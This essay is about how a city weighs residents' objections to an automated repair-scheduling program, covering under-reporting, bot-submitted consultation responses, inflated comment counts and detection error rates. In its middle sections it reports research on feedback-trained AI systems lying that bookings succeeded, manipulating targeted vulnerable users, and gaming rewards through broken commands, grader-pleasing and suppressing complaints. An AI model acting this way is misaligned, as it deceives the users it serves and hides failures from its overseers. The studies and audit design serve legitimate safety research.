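These legal rules don't give objectors a veto, because an agency that answers a significant comment can still reject it. Some moral theories come close to giving one. Scanlon criticizes the philosopher Gerald Gaus for requiring that every citizen have sufficient reason, by their own standards, to prefer a moral rule to having no rule. Under that requirement, a single person who thinks the needy are undeserving could block any duty to help them. In Scanlon's theory, a person who objects has to take account of everyone else's reasons, so a sincere objection can still fail.

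A requirement that nobody lose compared with the present would also create vetoes, and in the city they would belong to the majority. If Plan A is already in use, any one of the 900 ordinary residents could block Plan B because it would cost them three days. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a softer condition, in which people accept a personal loss if the average gain is large enough:

(1 − γ) × personal loss ≤ γ × average gain.

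Here γ runs from 0, for someone who accepts no loss, to 1, for someone who considers only the average. If a day without a ramp counts as two ordinary days, switching to Plan B gains residents a total of 4,000 − 2,700 = 1,300 days, or 1.3 each on average. People who would lose three days accept the switch only if their γ is at least 0.7, which is a high value to expect of every resident.

Giving the ramp users extra weight neither requires unanimity nor gives them a veto. If their days count double, they win the choice between Plans A and B by 4,000 to 2,700 but lose the choice between Plans B and C by 3,600 to 200. They would win the second choice only if each of their days counted as more than 36 ordinary ones. Proportional budgeting rules also limit a minority's power, by tying its claim to its share of the voters.

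A fixed limit, such as ten days for any ramp, is closer to a veto because it rules out every plan that exceeds it, however much that burdens others. The city could still adopt one if it first worked out the burden in an ordinary month, and let officials suspend the limit after a storm if they published their reasons.

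## Missing objections and systems that learn to prevent them

The city can weigh only the harms it knows about, whichever rule it uses to weigh objections. It found out about the 100 people stuck at home from a letter one of them wrote, and she might easily have stayed silent. When the city receives no objections, it may be that nothing is wrong, that people have no practical way to object, or that the system has learned to keep them from objecting.

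### People who do not object

To object, people must notice the harm, know that a system decided their case, find out where to write, have the time and language to write, and trust that writing is worthwhile. If 70 percent of the people who reach each of these five obstacles get past it, only 17 percent of those affected object. Sarah Meredith found out by accident that the Transplant Benefit Score existed, and could not have objected to it before then. A tenant who speaks little English may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to fill in the form, and someone whose last three letters got no reply may not write again.

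Some of these obstacles depend on where people live. Rigóczki and Kriska (2026), in *A részvételi költségvetés térbelisége Budapesten*, mapped 1,108 proposals to Budapest's participatory budget. The ten inner districts have 38 percent of the population but attracted half the proposals. Proposals per resident rose with income and the density of services. Part of the gap probably arises because people from the suburbs work and shop in the centre and suggest improvements there. But most in-person voting sites were also in the inner districts, and the city had few ways to advertise the program further out. An older resident of an outer district who doesn't use the internet might have had no practical way to take part.

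### Separating silence from the absence of problems

The earlier estimate of how much a lack of reports proves assumed that each ramp user had a 5 percent chance of writing in. A real city doesn't know this figure. A district that sends few reports may have few broken ramps, or its residents may seldom report them.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports to distinguish areas with few problems from areas where people seldom report them. They studied New York's 311 service, which takes residents' reports of problems such as fallen trees. Once a first report shows that a problem exists, further reports of it show how readily people report it.

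Suppose reports of a problem arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day. The average delay before the first one is then 1/λ days. The city never sees when a problem began, but it can count reports from the moment of the first one, sᵢ, until a cut-off eᵢ, such as an inspector's visit. If Mᵢ further reports of problem *i* arrive in that time, the estimate is

λ = Σ Mᵢ / Σ (eᵢ − sᵢ).

For example, the north and south of the invented city might each report ten broken ramps, and the city might track each ramp for 20 days after its first report, for a total of 200 days per district. If 40 further reports arrive from the north, the rate is 0.2 reports per ramp per day, and the average delay before the first report is 5 days. If 10 arrive from the south, the rate is 0.05 and the average delay is 20 days. Both districts reported the same number of ramps, but the southern ones had, on average,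 been broken four times as long when the city first heard about them. Liu and colleagues proved that once the duplicates are discarded, nobody can use such records to tell the two explanations apart.

They applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between 2017 and 2020. Even for similar problems, the estimated delay before the first report was about twice as long in Queens as in Manhattan.

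| Problem with an average-sized tree | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

Reporting rates differed by up to a factor of three between smaller areas. People reported faster in areas that were denser, richer, whiter and had more college graduates, though each association was modest. Including the city's own delays after a report, the median time from the start of a highest-risk problem to its repair was about 2 days in Manhattan and 14 in Queens.

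The researchers checked the method against a tropical storm in August 2020, because they knew roughly when it had damaged the trees. When they grouped incidents by predicted delay, the predictions matched the actual delays closely, with a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents, the correlation was only 0.20. The method is therefore suited to comparing neighbourhoods and types of problem, but not to dating individual incidents.

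An operator can use the estimates to rank repairs by when the problem probably began rather than by when somebody reported it. It can also send more crews to slow-reporting areas, or inspect those areas without waiting for reports. New York's parks department was considering all three options.

Any correction for missing complaints has to come before an optimizer uses the data. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a program that prioritizes complaints in New York, using a fairness term based on the number of complaints from each area. The paper acknowledges that this term inherits any gaps in reporting. Suppose residents report half of the problems in one district and a quarter in another. A program that fast-tracks 20 percent of complaints in each would look fair, but it would fast-track 10 percent of the problems in the first district and 5 percent in the second.

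Duplicates can't help with private harms. Many passers-by can independently report a fallen tree, but only the people in a flat know about its bed bugs. The city could learn from duplicate reports of broken ramps, which are public, that southern residents are slow to report them, and still not know that some of those residents are stuck indoors as a result. Records of who uses a service have a similar gap because, as *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) points out, they reflect access as well as need. Duplicates can be used to estimate how long reports are delayed, but they can't supply the reasons that people would have given.

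### Training on users' approval

In the 311 estimates, people's readiness to report depends on the place and the problem. It can also depend on what the system tells them.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration. The researchers started with a small chatbot that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and rated its replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. In one setting, a user asked it to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings to replies that mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often said that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it instead tried to talk the user out of the trip, for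 instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Neither user has any reason to complain that day. The one with the false confirmation will find out later, after the rating has affected the training, and the one who gave up on the trip may never find out.

In another setting, simulated users told a chatbot acting as a therapist about harmful plans, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement, and each user's description contained hints about which kind they were. Even when only 2 percent rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behave properly with everyone else. The users it harmed gave it good ratings, so an operator would not have noticed the problem from the average rating or from complaints.

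To reduce the harmful behaviour, Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, in some runs as much as 75 percent of it. This barely helped, though it improved the chatbot's scores on tests for flattery and toxic language. They also had an LLM judge remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about success, but the chatbot then talked more users out of booking, which the judge was worse at recognizing.

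The experiment shows what training can do if some users reward bad behaviour, but not how common such users are, because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward it.

Two companies have since reported related but less serious problems with real users. Meta trained a chatbot partly on predicted "Love" reactions, the hearts users can add to messages. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that the most strongly optimized version received 28 percent more hearts in a live test, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Too much optimization also led to repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", since people often use the heart to end a conversation. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the training signal came from a small and probably unusual share of conversations.

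Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes two ways in which the model avoided penalties. Cursor had been discarding cases in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools, so the model began issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor then started counting these commands as failures. The model also asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) says that, to users, the model had become "cautious and annoying". Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

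### Thanks for a failure

Written feedback does not remove the problem if people can't see what went wrong. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. One version learned from the audience's choices alone, and another also learned to predict the reasons behind them. On average, the two methods increased deceptive or otherwise harmful content by similar amounts, though the results varied by model and task. With one model, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 percent to 1.43 percent with choices alone and 1.27 percent with reasons. The audiences saw only the messages, so they could explain what had persuaded them but could not point out that it was false.

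Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a small model trains every night on the attempts that users, again simulated, seem to have liked. In an online shop, a second language model read each user's reaction and decided whether the attempt was worth learning from. The small model bought nothing for one shopper, who wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The second model gave this the top score. In three of five runs, one to three such polite farewells on the first night were enough to make the small model buy almost nothing afterwards.

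An improved reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. It mistook 1.0 percent of polite complaints and farewells for approval, compared with 15.8 percent for the earlier version. But better reading could not solve a problem that appeared in a customer-service test. Customers could not see the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked, and they often sincerely thanked it for failures. About 80 percent of the conversations that the reader accepted had in fact failed. After 30 days of training on the accepted conversations, the larger of the two models tested scored 2 percent on airline tasks, down from 25 percent.

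### Models that side with the grader

In these examples, training rewarded particular tricks. A model may also learn a more general strategy of working out what earns a high score and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its output) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

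Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model trained to follow its developers' wishes and one that seeks its grader's approval behave identically when both goals require the same actions. The researchers therefore set up a conflict between the two goals. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and company leaders who want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that swapped these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

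| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. The tendency to follow the grader's preferences also grew during training on average across 14 coding tests, though the trend was weak or mixed in some. The versions came from a training run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that the public used.

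More training may not remove reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will not be penalized. Nobody in this study graded a model on complaints, but if a city did, a strongly reward-seeking agent would have a reason to prevent a complaint whether or not it had fixed the ramp.

### When the number of complaints becomes a target

Suppose the woman's letter impresses the city, which changes the program's metric so that each complaint counts against the program. The number of complaints is the number of people harmed multiplied by the share of them who complain. The program can lower the number of complaints by harming fewer people or by making those it harms less likely to complain.

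| Option | Wait for the 100 ramp users | Share who complain | Complaints | Average wait for all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 30 days | 20% | 20 | 4.8 days |
| Plan B | 10 days | 10% | 10 | 5.5 days |
| Plan A, with complaints discouraged | 30 days | 5% | 5 | 4.8 days |

Discouraging complaints results in the fewest complaints and ties for the shortest average wait, so it scores best however the city weights the two measures. The ramp users are no better off than before, and the city is less likely to hear from them.

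An AI agent that answers residents' messages can discourage them from complaining, which a program that only draws up schedules can't do. It might promise a crew that is not coming, keep asking for another photograph, or file the complaint as a general enquiry. Composer's clarifying questions and broken commands kept bad outcomes out of the score in much the same way.

Rewarding the program for receiving more complaints would be no better, since it could then provoke trivial ones. The city should use the content of complaints to improve the metric, but should not include the number of complaints in it. As long as the city keeps phoning ramp users, its count of the days they are confined at home won't fall just because people stop writing.

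### Auditing people who did not complain

The city can also contact a random sample of people who have not complained. If 20 of the 100 confined ramp users write in, the other 80 are among the 980 people who don't. A sample of 50 would include about four of them on average and would miss all 80 about 1 percent of the time. A harm that affected only one of the 980 would have a 5 percent chance of being found in the same sample. The city could improve its chances by calling more people in areas where duplicates suggest that residents are slow to report.

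An auditor can't rely only on asking people whether they are satisfied, because a customer with a false booking confirmation would say that everything had gone well. The auditor has to check the booking with the airline, and then ask about things no record contains, such as whether the customer can get to the airport.

None of the studies above tested random audits of silent people, but Kongsilp's experiments show how valuable checked outcomes can be. In the shop, a model that trained only on attempts with a verified good outcome rose from 13 to about 62 points out of 100 within a week, and stayed there for the rest of a 60-day test. However, every outcome for that model was checked, which would not happen in an audit of 50 people. Verification, like any metric, also covers only what somebody decided to verify. In the customer-service test, most of the verified successes were airline tasks,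 and the larger model improved at those but got worse at telephone support, which it had not practised.

Auditors should select real cases after the agent has handled them. An agent that can detect an audit may behave well only during it, as the late version of o3 did when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Invented test cases may also miss the people who trigger the bad behaviour. The chatbot that targeted 2 percent of users looked no worse than before on standard tests. A random sample of 100 real conversations would have an 87 percent chance of including at least one of those users, but the auditor would have to read the chatbot's replies, because those users would give it good ratings.

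### A channel the optimizer does not run

If the scheduling agent also handles complaints about its schedules, it can delay, reclassify or lose them. A separate office with its own phone number and inbox prevents this. The office could also tell people directly that a program decided their case and how to object, which would help those who don't know there is anything to object to.

The closest evidence again comes from Kongsilp, who compared models that judged their own work with models that had a separate judge whose settings training could not change. Models that judged themselves improved for several days and then declined, even when they could read users' reactions. In a year-long test, three of five ended at zero. After two weeks, four of five models with the improved separate reader were still close to the one with verified outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to about the level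 of the self-judging models. Few of the attempts they learned from were failures, and Kongsilp doesn't know why they declined. Clear approval was rare, so they had only about two examples a day to learn from.

A separate office also doesn't help people whom the agent has already misled, because they don't write to any office. To avoid being misled itself, as the Ombudsman was over Robodebt, the office needs its own access to the original messages and repair records, including those for cases the agent marked as invalid, withdrawn or resolved. Some people in those cases may have stopped writing because the agent told them a crew was on its way.

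## Detecting false and coordinated objections

The city can also receive objections from people who do not exist. In October 2023, the UK government opened a consultation on phasing out tobacco sales and reducing vaping among children. It received 118,756 responses, and the Department of Health and Social Care concluded that bots had submitted 90,835 of them.

### The vaping consultation

Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, two public health researchers, studied the episode in an October 2026 paper for the journal Tobacco Control. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a report on their paper, all but two of the flagged responses answered only three questions, and over 99.9 percent of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Of all responses, 81.3 percent opposed the restrictions, but 79.6 percent of the unflagged ones supported them. The government excluded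 the flagged responses, and the ban went ahead.

The bots were crude. The UK government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) explains that their data did not fit the path of someone filling in the form by hand. Many responses were duplicates that arrived in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. The impossible path is the strongest of these signs, because real people could produce some of the others. Respondents could skip questions, so a real person who cared only about disposable vapes might also have answered just three, and a hundred students in one hall of residence might share an IP address.

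The department has not disclosed its exact methods and refused to release the metadata, so Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification or find out who sent the responses. A large error seems unlikely because the responses were so uniform, but nobody has measured how many real people the department excluded.

None of the flagged responses gave a reason. The bots left all 27 of the form's optional text boxes empty, though each had room for 300 words. A program could have ticked the three boxes without AI, although The Guardian described the bots as AI bots. They would not have misled an official who ignored the totals and read only the written comments.

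The next campaign could fill in the boxes. Filling all 27 to the word limit for 90,835 invented people would take about 736 million words. A language model could write them for about $736, at a hypothetical price of one dollar per million words.

### One comment that counted as 999,999

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment counts on Regulations.gov, where Americans comment on proposed federal rules, without using a bot. People who attached a file could state how many people or organizations it represented, and the site added that number, up to 999,999, to the total. Haddad and Marcum (2026), in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, describe testing this in July on a proposal about public lands. The total went from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

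News outlets reported that a proposed rule on federal grants had drawn 500,000 comments. Regulations.gov still shows 496,606 comments received and 164,654 posted for that rule. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, found that the agency running the site had closed the loophole on September 4 by removing a question, but had not corrected the old totals. A maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada aircraft model still shows 656,575 comments received and four posted. Marcum and Haddad could not prove that somebody had inflated this total, but they could not think of another explanation.

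A large gap between the number of comments received and the number posted can also have an innocent explanation. The Environmental Protection Agency often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones, which probably explains much of the gap for a recent water rule on which it received 121,798 comments and posted 2,095.

One reader of Haddad and Marcum's article argued for keeping bulk submissions. He had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 submitted as containing more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only from groups that were not legitimate organizations. He argued that if organizations can't submit their members' comments together, they will tell each member to comment separately, which will give officials more to sort through. He suggested accepting bulk files only from organizations that give a tax number.

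### Four kinds of suspicious message

An operator that treats every suspicious message as fake will discard some from people with real grievances.

| Who sent it | Whether to count the sender | What to do with the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or someone using another person's name | No | Check it if a check is cheap |
| A real person using a template | Yes | Answer it once for everyone who sent it |
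| A real person helped by AI | Yes | Confirm the details with the sender |
| A real person giving a false reason | Yes, as a person but not as a case of the harm | Check it against independent evidence |

A complaint from an invented resident can still describe a ramp that really is broken, so it may justify a visit. But it shouldn't add to an estimate of how many people the ramp affects.

Campaigns often give people a template to send. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reported that 26 percent of individual vape users' responses to an Australian consultation contained text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry. In an earlier British consultation on plain cigarette packaging, 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. People who send a template may believe all of it. The main problem is that officials can't see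 who wrote the text, so a company can have its customers send its arguments without declaring its interest.

The British vaping consultation required respondents to disclose any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 disclosed links. The government summarized their views but did not consider them when deciding its policy, citing an international treaty that requires it to protect health policy from the industry. A city would usually do better to check an interested party's claim more carefully than to ignore it. A builder who reports a broken ramp may want the repair contract, but his report may still be accurate.

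AI can help people who have trouble objecting on their own, such as a tenant who speaks little English. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) gives the example of a newcomer to rulemaking who uses AI to draft a comment. But the AI may add details the person never gave. If it changes "a few weeks" to "thirty days", an official may find the figure wrong and dismiss everything else in the letter, so it is worth calling the sender before rejecting the letter.

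People who give false reasons are the hardest to catch by checking who sent a message or how they wrote it. A man who wants his street lamp mended sooner can give his real name and write the message himself, but lie about being unable to go out.

### What each detection method finds

The simplest way to find copies is to compare short runs of words. "I cannot leave home while the ramp is broken" contains seven runs of three words, and so does "I cannot leave home until the ramp is fixed". The sentences share three of these runs, and there are eleven distinct runs in total, so their overlap is 3/11, or 0.27. A program groups messages whose overlap exceeds some threshold. One US agency used such a tool to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones, according to the White House.

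This saves reading time, but it only finds shared wording, which doesn't show whether the senders are real. It also misses paraphrases. "With my ramp out of order, I am stuck indoors" shares no three-word sequence with either sentence above. A program that compares meanings would group all three, but it would also group independent letters from people with the same problem.

Timing and network traces can reveal a bot that sends thousands of messages from a few connections. But a news story can also produce a burst of genuine letters, and many people may object from the same library or care home. A bot's operator can avoid detection by spreading messages over several weeks and many connections. Tests such as reCAPTCHA, which Regulations.gov was using in 2024 to check that commenters were human, make automated campaigns harder but don't detect a person who submits false comments by hand.

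Identity checks can show whether a named person exists. In 2017, the US communications regulator received more than 20 million comments on rules for internet providers. Marcum and Paine attribute most of them to a bot scheme. After an investigation, New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A college student submitted about 7.7 million under invented names, while a campaign funded by broadband companies submitted about 8.5 million, many using real people's names without their consent. Checking names against a register of residents would catch the student's comments but miss many of the campaign's.

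A login tied to an official identity document would probably have stopped both, but it would also keep some affected people from objecting. In the earlier example, 17 percent of affected people got past five obstacles to complaining. If the login stopped three in ten of them, only 12 percent would get through. The city can inspect a broken ramp without knowing who reported it, so it can accept anonymous reports and ask for identification only when it needs to count people.

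Contacting a sample of named authors works well for stolen names. Suppose 500 of 10,000 objections use other people's names, and the city writes to 400 of the named authors. About 20 will be people whose names someone has stolen. If half of everyone contacted replies, the city receives about 200 answers, 10 of them denials, which correctly suggests that 5 percent of the objections are fake. (People who discover that someone has used their name may be more likely to reply, which would raise the estimate.)

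The method works less well for detecting invented people, because they never reply and many real people don't either. Of the 400 letters, 20 would be addressed to invented people and 380 to real people, half of whom would not answer. Real people would therefore account for 190 of the 210 unanswered letters, or more than nine-tenths. The city should not discard an objection just because its author didn't answer a letter.

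The error rate of software that detects AI-written text can be very high. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on English essays that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. On average, the detectors wrongly classified 61 percent of these essays as AI-generated, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have changed since then, but even a perfect one could not show whether an AI-written objection came from an invented resident or a real one who used a chatbot.

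### Scoring a report by how well it predicts others

Another approach, called peer prediction, scores a report by how much it helps to predict what other people report about the same thing. Lu and colleagues extended it to written reports in 2024 by having a language model make the predictions. In simplified form, the score is

log p(*y* | *x*) − log p(*y*),

where *x* is the report and *y* is somebody else's report. The score is positive if *x* made *y* less surprising. Lu and colleagues proved that, when the model predicts well enough, honest and careful reporting is approximately the best strategy for each person, provided that everyone else is honest too. In a test on reviews of machine-learning papers, human-written reviews scored higher on average than reviews by GPT-4, which in turn scored higher than reviews by GPT-3.5. A difference in averages is not an error rate, though, and doesn't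 show how often the method would misjudge a single review.

Suppose that 1 percent of the city's letters mention confinement, but once one letter about a ramp mentions it, the model assigns a 20 percent chance that another letter about the same ramp will too. If the other letter does, the score is log(0.20/0.01), or about 3.0. If it doesn't, the score is log(0.80/0.99), or about −0.2. An honest writer whose neighbours mention confinement 20 percent of the time scores 0.4 on average, while a writer who invents a case, and whose neighbours mention confinement only 1 percent of the time, averages −0.2.

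However, a coordinated group can defeat the method. If half of the other letters about that ramp come from the same group and repeat the lie, the lie's average score rises to about 1.4, more than three times the honest writer's. The method also gives a woman who is the only person confined by a broken ramp as bad a score as a lone liar, because none of her neighbours has the same problem. It could therefore penalize the kind of objection that reveals an omitted factor.

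The city could reduce the first problem by comparing letters only with reports it collected itself, for example by phoning randomly chosen people who use the ramp. This would not help the woman if nobody else was confined, so the city should not reject a letter because of a low score.

### When most flagged messages are genuine

A detector that seems accurate can flag more genuine objections than fake ones. Suppose 500 of 10,000 objections are fake, and the detector catches 90 percent of the fakes but also flags 5 percent of the genuine objections. It would then flag 450 fake objections and 475 genuine ones.

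| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Genuine | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 925 | 9,075 | 10,000 |

More than half of the flagged objections are genuine because there are so many genuine ones. If the city deletes everything the detector flags, it loses 475 genuine objections, and a reason that only one person gave has a 5 percent chance of being lost.

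The losses may also fall more heavily on one group. Suppose 1,000 of the genuine writers used AI because they were not confident in English, and the detector wrongly flags 20 percent of them. If it also flags about 3.2 percent of the other 8,500, its overall error rate for genuine writers is still 5 percent. But the people who used AI wrote 200 of the 475 wrongly flagged objections, and only about a tenth of all the genuine ones.

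In the vaping consultation, fakes greatly outnumbered genuine responses. If the department's classification is correct, the same detector would have flagged about 81,750 fakes and 1,400 real people, so 98 percent of the flagged responses would have been fake. But with this many fakes, a 90 percent detection rate is too low for an accurate count of opinion. The detector would have missed about 9,080 fakes, a quarter of the remaining responses, and support for the restrictions would have appeared to be about 59 percent instead of 79.6 percent.

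Combining tests helps if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the city applies a second test with the same error rates to the 925 flagged objections. It would flag 405 of the 450 fakes but only about 24 of the 475 genuine ones. But the errors might well be related. Members of a tenants' association who write at one meeting could use the same template and internet connection and send their objections within the same ten minutes, and so fail several tests at once. A person should review flagged messages and keep them in the file, so that an official can still find a reason worth checking.

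### AI-assisted complaints about finance

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards people's complaints to banks, lenders and credit bureaus, and its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives the totals.

| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Chen (2026), in *Generative AI Complaints to CFPB Rose Fivefold*, reports that the researcher Chris Schmitz attributes a fivefold increase by September 2026 to ordinary people using AI to finish complaints they would once have abandoned. The CFPB instead emphasizes misuse by credit repair companies and others. People pay these companies to get damaging entries removed from their credit records. About 88 percent of the 2025 complaints concerned credit or consumer reporting. This fits the CFPB's explanation, but it could also fit Schmitz's,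 since people with errors in their records have a strong reason to complain.

AI can't explain the whole rise, because complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) analysed 687,241 complaint narratives from January 2022 to August 2024 and estimated that AI had helped to write roughly 18 percent of the text by the end of that period. Even if 18 percent of all complaints in 2024 would not have been filed without AI, the CFPB would still have received about 2.6 million others, far more than in 2023. AI may have played a much larger part since then. The estimate also doesn't measure how many complaints were false.

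Companies returned about 469,800 complaints in 2025 because they suspected fraud, nearly 8 percent of those the CFPB had sent them. A single national credit bureau accounted for more than 90 percent of these returns. Either that bureau received far more suspicious complaints than other companies, or it applied a looser standard for suspecting fraud. The figures don't show which, and each company judged the complaints made against it.

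The CFPB has described its complaint system as "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", according to WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB?* (2026). Yet companies reported giving relief other than money, such as correcting a record, in response to 40 percent of complaints about credit and consumer reporting. Some companies may have removed accurate entries because that was cheaper than investigating, but the high rate of corrections is still a reason to be cautious about dismissing the complaints as fictitious.

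Text matching is a particular problem when people draft complaints with chatbots. An article on Mondaq reports that the CFPB has acknowledged that people's use of ChatGPT to write complaints conflicts with credit bureaus' use of software that rejects batches with common phrases. Two strangers with real errors in their records may get similar sentences from the same chatbot and have their complaints rejected together. Meanwhile, a credit repair company can ask the chatbot to word each of its complaints differently so that they don't match.

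The CFPB changed its complaint portal in June 2026, citing abuse by credit repair firms and social media influencers (Berry 2026, *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*). In August it announced it would stop publishing complaint narratives because they were one-sided (Berry 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). Every complaint is one-sided, and the CFPB could have dealt with this by publishing companies' replies alongside the narratives. Without the narratives, outside researchers will find it harder to tell whether thousands of people are describing the same real error or repeating the same false claim.

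AI also makes complaints look better argued. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined complaints in US federal civil cases brought by people without lawyers. Among complaints not written on a standard form, those that a detector flagged as AI-written had a median legal citation density of 6.01, compared with 3.98 for those from before AI. On standard forms, flagged complaints had fewer citations than the others. Forms may have limited how much legal argument AI could add, though the people who used them may also have differed in other ways.

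A well-argued complaint may still be false. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of automated decisions on bank complaints, had a model rate how severe the described harm was and how clearly the writer alleged an error by the bank, but instructed it not to judge whether the complaint was justified. An operator also needs to keep these ratings separate from whether a complaint is justified, because a language model can write an invented complaint that rates highly on both severity and clarity.

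### Whether judging reasons removes the incentive to flood

If an operator answers each distinct reason once, as US agencies can when many people send the same comment, ten thousand copies should have no more effect than one. The vaping bots would have had no effect, since they gave no reasons. This is a strong argument for reading reasons, but it applies only to floods of votes and copies.

Once officials have sorted the reasons, they also tend to start counting again, this time how often each reason appears. In the vaping consultation, the department judged how strong each theme in organizations' comments was by how often it came up. A campaign could exploit this by having a language model word one reason in thousands of ways. Even an official who intends to answer every reason may check the most common ones first.

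A campaign can also submit many different reasons. Suppose residents have raised 50 genuine problems and the city can investigate 200 claims a month. If the campaign adds 5,000 plausible false claims and the city picks claims at random, it will investigate about two of the genuine problems that month. If the campaign's aim is to delay action on the genuine problems, it can succeed even if the city believes none of the false claims.

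If the aim is to get a false claim accepted, a flood gives the sender more attempts. Suppose each false reason has a 1 percent chance of passing the city's check by mistake. With *N* different reasons and independent mistakes, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^*N*.

If each false reason has an independent 1 percent chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is 63 percent for 100 reasons and over 99 percent for 500. Writing 500 plausible reasons by hand took weeks. AI has removed most of that work, so the incentive to submit false reasons now depends mainly on how well the city checks claims and how much a sender gains if it wrongly accepts one.

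A second check before any change to the metric would greatly reduce the risk of acting on a false reason. If it also had a 1 percent chance of passing a false reason, independently of the first check, the chance that at least one of 500 got through both would fall to about 5 percent. The extra work is manageable because only claims that pass the first check need the second. Changing how the program schedules every repair also justifies more checking than sending a crew to one ramp.

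The first check must take little staff time, or officials will be too busy with false objections to investigate real ones. The form can ask where the problem is and when it began, so that a program can compare the answers with repair records before an official reads the letter. If only 50 of the 5,000 invented objections match a real open repair, the city can investigate those and all 50 genuine problems within its monthly limit of 200. Senders could make this check less effective by copying details from a public map of open repairs. The records could also be wrong, as they were for the ramp that the website listed as repaired, so the city should investigate a sample of the claims that don't match.

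Value judgments are harder to filter, because no repair record shows how much a day indoors should count. A language model can write a thousand moral arguments for Plan B. If one of them is new and convincing, the city has reason to consider it, whoever wrote it. But the city shouldn't treat the number of arguments as evidence that residents feel strongly. It can learn how strongly they feel only by asking them.

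People will also have a reason to inflate totals as long as newspapers and politicians respond to them. The supposed 500,000 comments on the grants rule made news even though US law required officials to consider only what the comments said. A city that publishes the number of letters it received should also publish the number of distinct reasons they gave, and explain that neither figure measures public opinion as a poll would.

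Finally, a strict filter gives people another reason to send fakes. If the city discards every message that resembles a known fake, somebody who prefers Plan A could send a thousand clumsy imitations of the woman's letter so that the filter discards hers too. Grouping the messages and checking the claim they share would defeat this tactic, because an official would still visit the ramp and find it broken, then call the woman and confirm that she couldn't leave home.
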